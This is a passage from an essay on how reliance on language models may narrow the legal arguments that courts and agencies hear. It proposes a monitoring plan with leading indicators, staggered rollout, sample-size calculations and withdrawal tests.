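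Appeals and separate opinions can revive a reading, but *Deleon* shows how long that may take. In 1994 the Eleventh Circuit held that a robber physically restrains victims by leaving them no alternative but to comply. All three judges in *Deleon* thought this was wrong, because it made the word "physically" meaningless, but they had to apply it. In that court a panel must follow an earlier panel's decision, even if the earlier judges overlooked an argument, until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. Rosenbaum and her colleagues could only affirm the sentence and call for the full court to reconsider the rule.

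Because of the rule on overlooked arguments, missing a good argument in the first case on a question could matter more than missing it in many later cases. If the lawyers in the first case all rely on a model and miss the argument, a later panel can't reopen the question just because someone has since found it.

Models might also weaken an entrenched reading. In *Deleon*, the 30 answers supported the judges' criticism of the precedent. A lawyer who asked a model about the phrase without checking the case law would have got the reading the court had rejected.

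The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, adopted the narrower view in *Amendment 832*. Under that view, using a gun to restrict a victim's movement is not enough by itself. The change took effect with the new manual (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025) on November 1, 2025, 31 years after the original decision. Five other appeals courts, including the Seventh Circuit, already took the narrower view. The Eleventh Circuit had borrowed the Seventh Circuit's earlier reading in 1994, and that reading stayed in force there after the Seventh Circuit changed its own.

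The Commission's stated reason was consistency. Judges also disagreed about a related increase for using a firearm. Because of the two disputes, pointing a gun at a robbery victim could add anywhere from five to eight levels to the seriousness of the offence, which meant different punishments for the same conduct.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how law limits differences in interpretation through precedent, appeals and shared interpretive rules. They propose similar limits for models that apply written principles, and their methods made a panel of models agree more often across 5,000 scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticize this approach for treating disagreement as noise. They argue that if a principle has several reasonable readings, complete agreement among models could be more troubling than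 disagreement because it would hide the choice among those readings.

Variety and consistency both matter to courts, but at different times. Once a court has heard the competing readings, a single rule lets courts treat people alike and lets people plan. If the readings become uniform before anyone has argued about them, the court gets consistency without having compared alternatives. The Sentencing Commission could choose between two readings because different courts had spent years applying each of them.

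## A monitoring plan that could detect narrowing early

Courts and agencies could detect a narrowing range of arguments by having staff answer the same contested questions with and without a model, starting before they adopt it. Most of the methods they would need already exist. The main obstacle is that a small office can't write enough texts to detect any narrowing that isn't large.

### Which signs should appear first

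A model's default arguments would probably spread from individual drafts to whole teams, then to the arguments that decision-makers weigh, and finally to decisions. If so, the indicators should move in this order:

| Expected order | Indicator | Why it should move at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overlap between staff drafts and the model's default arguments | It rises as soon as people keep the model's suggestions |
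| 2 | Loss of rare arguments | Models often omit them, and only a few people have to switch before one disappears |
| 3 | Between-group diversity | It falls once several teams have moved to the same default |
| 4 | Counterarguments considered | They become fewer when memos stop raising rival readings |
| 5 | Variety of decisions | It falls after decision-makers have seen mostly one reading for some time |

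This order is a hypothesis that nobody appears to have tested. An agency could test it by giving its teams access to a model at different times and recording what share of its eventual change each indicator had reached after three, six and twelve months. The date a change becomes statistically significant would be a poor guide, because indicators with more data reach significance sooner. The hypothesis would be wrong if decisions became uniform while drafts stayed varied. That could happen if decision-makers consulted a model themselves, as some federal judges already do for research.

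The agency measures the first indicator by asking the model each question many times, listing the arguments that appear in most answers, and calculating the share of staff arguments that match the list. Texts from before adoption show how much overlap occurs without the model, since a lawyer and a model can reach the same good argument independently. The structure of a text may also show a model's influence. In the Times debates, Kim and colleagues found that models moved from supporting a claim to proposing a remedy more than twice as often as people did (29.4 against 12.3 per cent).

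Chat logs might change before drafts do. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for a loss of diversity over time, both across all users and within individual heavy users' conversations, in WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. An agency could make the same two comparisons with its own logs, though staff who know someone reads their logs may ask different questions.

To count counterarguments, coders must label the parts of each argument. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around six parts that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished. Two of these are the rebuttal, which gives conditions under which a claim may fail, and the qualifier, which limits the claim's strength or scope. Coders could count the different rebuttals and qualifiers in each set of memos. The study of the system included only four professionals, so an agency should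 test the labels on its own memos first.

Uniform decisions are the hardest sign to interpret. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case from an earlier experiment with 61 US federal judges and asked it to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. The injured passenger's pain and suffering came to $750,000, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. In half the versions the court sat in Wyoming, where courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half it sat in South Dakota, whose looser standard pointed to the state where both parties lived.

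GPT-5 chose the legally correct state, as the experiment defined it, every time. The judges did so 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. A court that followed GPT-5 would become much more consistent. In Wyoming, that would mostly remove errors. In South Dakota, as Posner and Saran point out, some judges may have been using discretion that the standard gives them, so following GPT-5 could also remove defensible decisions.

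### What one agency would set up

Before adopting the assistant, the agency seals an archive of drafts, memos and decisions. It includes drafts because they can contain arguments that a supervisor cut from the finished decision. Sealing the archive keeps the assistant from searching it, since old texts could then shape new ones and spoil the comparison. At each review, coders receive archived and new texts mixed together, so a change in how they code can't be mistaken for a change in what staff argue.

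Topics vary across the archive, so the agency also needs a fixed set of contested questions. Split court decisions are a good source. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 489 US Supreme Court cases for *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* In each case, one majority opinion and one dissent gave opposite answers to the same question, so judges have defended at least two answers. For open questions, the agency could use disagreements among lower courts that no higher court has resolved. Specialists would list the defensible readings of each question in advance and add any good ones that staff raise later.

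The bank also needs a rule for retiring questions. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses when a question should have several valid answers. It cites Zollman's argument that a community that converges too quickly can settle on an inferior theory, while temporary diversity of positions improves results in the long run. By this argument, a legal question belongs in the bank until a court has heard the competing readings and chosen one. It should then move to a separate list of settled questions, on which staff ought to agree.

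The agency gives the model to teams in random order, a few months apart. Teams that are still waiting show how arguments would have changed anyway, for example because of a new ruling. After a team gets access, it still writes a random fifth of its drafts without the model. If these drafts are more uniform than those of teams still waiting, people may be reusing the model's arguments when they write without it.

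Coders must not know a text's date, its author's team or whether the author used a model. Model-written prose is often recognizable, so someone else should restate each argument in one plain sentence before the coders see it. The agency should also ask drafters in confidence whether they followed the rules, since some ICML reviewers admitted using language models despite a ban.

### What partial adoption can hide

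During a gradual rollout, overall variety may hardly change, or may even rise, before it falls sharply. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, derive the pattern from the pairs of texts in a mixed collection. If a share x of staff use the model, the diversity of all their texts is

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{none}} + x^2 D_{\text{model}} + 2x(1-x) D_{\text{mixed}}$$

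The three D terms are the average differences between two unaided texts, between two assisted texts, and between an unaided text and an assisted one. If a researcher groups texts by the reading they defend, D is the chance that two randomly chosen texts defend different readings.

The first row of results below uses the ambulance briefs. For unaided staff, it uses each reading's share of the briefs before adoption, and for assisted staff, each reading's share after adoption. In the second row, every assisted brief defends a new reading that no unaided brief uses.

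| Share of staff using the model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted briefs favour reading A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Assisted briefs all defend a new reading | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

In the second case, a review at 25 per cent adoption would show a small gain in variety, even though full adoption would leave a single reading. An agency can avoid being misled by estimating the three D terms from its first few teams and using them to calculate the variety at full adoption.

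Nguyen and colleagues tested such predictions on short stories and scientific hypotheses, with 50 texts for each task and way of working. Diversity generally fell as more people used a single model. When the assistant drew on five models and a range of personas, diversity was in several cases highest when only some people used it. Predictions that accounted for how varied the assistant's texts were, how far they were from human texts and how much the assistant influenced users had about half the error of predictions based on adoption alone (0.016 against 0.031).

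The researchers simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate groups. In a real office, the people who start using a model first may differ from those who start later, and colleagues who don't use it may still read drafts by those who do.

The agency should also record what each person used the model for, because studies disagree about which uses reduce variety. Dong and Yakura found that a pool of metaphors narrowed when AI supplied the ideas but stayed nearly as varied as unaided work when AI only polished people's own ideas. Nguyen and colleagues found more variety when AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text than when people supplied ideas and AI wrote the text. Both studies used embeddings to measure variety, so human phrasing may account for some of the variety in the text people wrote from AI's ideas. Counting the arguments in legal drafts produced each way would show which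 pattern holds for legal work.

### Separating post-training from AI use in general

To separate the effect of post-training from that of any shared source of suggestions, the agency would need a third group that uses a base model:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Base model against no model | The effect of getting suggestions from a model at all |
| Post-trained model against its own base model | The effect of post-training |
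| Version with SFT only against the final version | The effect of the later stages, including preference tuning |

The versions must come from the same base model, unlike the two that Padmakumar and He compared. The published versions of Olmo 3 would meet this condition.

Because a base model only continues text, all these groups should receive suggestions as autocomplete. Another group could use the final version as a chat assistant, which is closer to normal practice. The agency should also record how much of the suggested text people keep. Padmakumar and He found that the similarity between essays was more closely related to the share of model-written text when people used the tuned model than when they used the base model.

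This experiment is too large for most institutions to run alone. Suppose 60 per cent of arguments are unique without a model, 57 per cent with a base model and 50 per cent with a post-trained one. Detecting the seven-point effect of post-training would take about 790 independent arguments per group, and detecting the three-point effect of suggestions in general would take about 4,200. Several agencies could share one question bank and pool their answers.

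### How many texts it takes

The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of independent arguments needed in each period:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The figure 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change, at 80 per cent. For a fall in the unique rate from 60 to 50 per cent, n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384.

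Arguments about the same question are not independent, because some questions invite more variety than others. If arguments come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 690. That means 138 questions with five short memos each. At half an hour per memo, one review would take 345 hours of staff time. A smaller office could detect only larger losses:

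| Arguments per period, in groups of five | Smallest detectable fall from 60% |
|---|---|
| 100 | to 34% |
| 300 | to 45% |
| 690 | to 50% |
| 1,500 | to 53% |

Using the same questions in both periods reduces the number of arguments needed. If the correlation came entirely from lasting differences between questions, those differences would cancel out and about 307 arguments would be enough. But part of the correlation comes from matching itself, because one match makes two arguments non-unique, so the real figure is between 307 and 690. A pilot on archived texts could narrow this range.

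Rare arguments need a different approach because they can be missing from a sample by chance. An argument that 2 per cent of writers use has a 1.8 per cent chance of being absent from 200 independent texts (0.98²⁰⁰), so its absence would be a warning. An argument that 0.5 per cent use has a 37 per cent chance of being absent, and the agency would need 598 texts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

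Tracking rare arguments as a group takes fewer drafts than tracking each one separately. Suppose specialists register 40 rare arguments, each of which appears in 0.5 per cent of drafts, and no draft contains more than one. Then 20 per cent of drafts contain a registered argument, and detecting a fall to 10 per cent takes only about 196 independent drafts per period. The agency must choose the list before it compares periods. If it picked arguments because they happened to appear in the archive, many would be missing from any second sample even if nothing had changed.

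### Instruments for legal arguments

Existing classifiers can help coders find legal arguments, but they are not accurate enough to replace the coders. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* trained a classifier for eight types of argument on 272 decisions of the Czech Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court, in which legal experts had labelled 9,183 paragraphs. The researchers used a further 300,511 decisions to adapt models to legal Czech, and they plan to classify large numbers of decisions.

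They score the models with a balanced F1, which averages the F1 for presence with the F1 for absence. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of real cases it finds. The best models scored 82.6 for detecting paragraphs that contain an argument, 77.5 for naming the argument's type and 83.8 for classifying whole decisions as formalistic or not.

The second figure flatters the classifier, because most paragraphs contain no argument of any given type. A program that never found one would score 49.4. On presence alone, the best model's F1 averaged 56.1, with large differences between types:

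| Argument type | F1 for presence | Agreement between coders, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Case law | 79.5 | 0.95, 0.94 |
| Principles and values | 74.8 | 0.76, 0.65 |
| Doctrine | 63.9 | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Wording | 57.6 | 0.54, 0.28 |
| Purpose | 55.1 | 0.63, 0.65 |
| Practical consequences | 46.9 | 0.20, 0.21 |
| Legislative history | 36.2 | 0.68, 0.80 |
| Place in the legal system | 34.8 | 0.35, 0.42 |

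Agreement here means a form of Krippendorff's alpha, for which the usual standard is 0.8. A better model would not solve the problem where trained coders disagree with each other, as they do on practical consequences.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) tested four models on decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The canons are the four traditional grounds for interpreting a statute: its wording, its place in the legal system (systematic arguments), its history and its purpose. Averaged over seven yes-or-no tasks, the models' F1 ranged from 70.4 to 79.2. Average F1 was 82.9 for arguments from wording and 58.4 for systematic arguments, which were also the hardest type for the Czech classifier.

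The labels come from one annotator and 28 decisions, and a quarter of the test items for each canon were positive, far more than in ordinary text. A model might have a precision and recall of 83 per cent on such a test. If only 5 per cent of the sentence pairs in real decisions were positive, the same error rates would reduce its precision to 44 per cent, so more than half of the arguments it reported would be false positives.

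American tools cover more cases but fewer details of the arguments. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (2026) describes a database of 440,000 published appeals-court opinions from 1892 to 2025. Its machine coding matches human coders 85 to 90 per cent of the time on key facts, such as issues and types of litigant, and 80 per cent of the time on whether a decision is liberal or conservative. This could help researchers compare similar cases across years. An earlier article by Posner and Saran, *Judge AI* (2026), cites a narrower study by Choi, in which GPT found uses of a single canon, the rule against surplusage, about as accurately as research assistants did.

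### What argument types miss

An interpretation could disappear from the briefs a court receives even if the types of argument in them stayed the same. In the park example, one reading admits the ambulance for safety and another excludes it for quiet, but both rely on the rule's purpose. If every brief that argued for quiet argued for safety instead, the number of arguments from purpose would not change.

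The Czech labels also leave out arguments that the court explicitly rejected. Those arguments matter for monitoring because a rejection is evidence that somebody raised the argument and the court considered it. Ringe notes that the four canons do not cover every way a court can argue.

Part of Ringe's method could help. It finds sentences in which the court gives a statutory provision a particular meaning, then links supporting sentences to that reading. The link matters because a sentence about the wording of one section of the German electoral act can be a systematic argument about another. Researchers could group the readings and count them, but they would need to test how accurately a program does this over whole decisions. Until then, lawyers should identify readings by hand and use classifiers to find the passages worth checking.

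### False alarms, padding and biased coders

An agency that tests five indicators every quarter runs 20 tests a year. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 per cent. Acting only when the same indicator fails in two consecutive quarters would reduce that chance to about 4 per cent. However, it would delay action by at least three months and miss more real losses. If a single test detects a loss 80 per cent of the time, two consecutive tests would both detect it only 64 per cent of the time.

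Arguments should converge when the law becomes settled, and if the agency compared only two dates, this would look like an effect of the model. A new precedent would also affect teams still waiting for the model, so the agency should measure how much more the range narrowed among teams with access than among those still waiting. It can also check answers to the listed settled questions. If the model makes those answers more alike and more accurate, it is helping on those questions, regardless of its effect on contested ones.

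If managers reward variety, staff can pad memos with weak arguments, and a model makes this easy by supplying extra arguments of uneven quality on request. The agency should count only arguments that a specialist would be willing to sign after a blind review. It should also keep the question bank confidential and leave the scores out of performance reviews.

Models that code the arguments may share the bias under study. Zheng and colleagues asked ten models how a judge would answer the central question in Supreme Court cases, without describing the judge. On average, the models gave the majority's answer 91 per cent of the time. They may have memorised the outcomes, or they may default to the kind of answer the winning side gave. Either could lead a coding model to overlook a dissenting argument or code it as a more familiar one.

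Such mistakes can hide a real loss. Suppose the unique rate falls from 60 to 50 per cent, but the coding model wrongly matches 40 per cent of unique arguments with others. The measured rate would then fall from 36 to 30 per cent, and detecting this smaller fall would take about 960 independent arguments instead of 384.

A second coding model is a useful check but not a sufficient one. When Yao extracted the opinions again with a different model, the ranking of conditions was almost identical (a correlation of 0.986), but two models that miss the same arguments would also agree. A better test is to plant common and rare arguments in sample memos and compare how often the coding model finds each kind. Human coders need testing too, since Zheng and colleagues' three law-trained annotators agreed with one another only 69 per cent of the time on questions of legal philosophy.

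### Withdrawing the model

To test for entrenchment, the agency takes the model away from a random half of the teams that use it and measures whether their range of arguments returns. The share of the loss that they recover is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{during}}}{D_{\text{without}} - D_{\text{during}}}$$

D_during is the diversity of their arguments just before withdrawal, and D_after is the diversity some time later. D_without is the diversity in teams that have never had the model, measured at the same time as D_after. An R of 1 means that the range has fully returned, and an R of 0 means that none of it has returned so far. If the unique rate is 50 per cent with the model, 58 per cent after withdrawal and 60 per cent in teams without it, R is 0.8. Some teams have to wait until the test ends before they get the model.

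The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough example. While students used ChatGPT, their answers were more similar to one another than the control group's, by an average of 0.13. The gap was about 77 per cent smaller (0.03) on the first day without ChatGPT and 55 per cent smaller (0.06) a month later, although the paper's title emphasizes that homogeneity persists. The object changed each time and the groups were small, so the apparent reversal may be chance.

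Quality scores can't replace a measure of the range of arguments, because good answers can still be alike. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people who had used AI did no worse when they answered follow-up questions without it, and some did slightly better. But the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same task. An agency should measure the range after a week, a month and six months, using both familiar and new questions.

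Distinguishing a full recovery from a half recovery would take more data than detecting the original loss. If the unique rate fell from 60 to 50 per cent, a half recovery would bring it to 55 per cent, only five points below a full recovery. Detecting that difference takes about 1,530 independent arguments per group, or 2,750 if the arguments come in sets of five with the same correlation as before.

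To find the cause of a lasting loss, the agency can first remove the model, then remove the summaries and templates staff saved from it. If the range returns only after the second step, the documents were keeping it narrow. If it doesn't return at all, staff may no longer know the missing arguments, and the agency could give some teams older briefs and treatises to see whether the arguments return. In a court, the range could return in clerks' memos while judges remained bound by a precedent set when the court used the model. The test should therefore measure separately which readings staff can still produce and which the court is still free to adopt.
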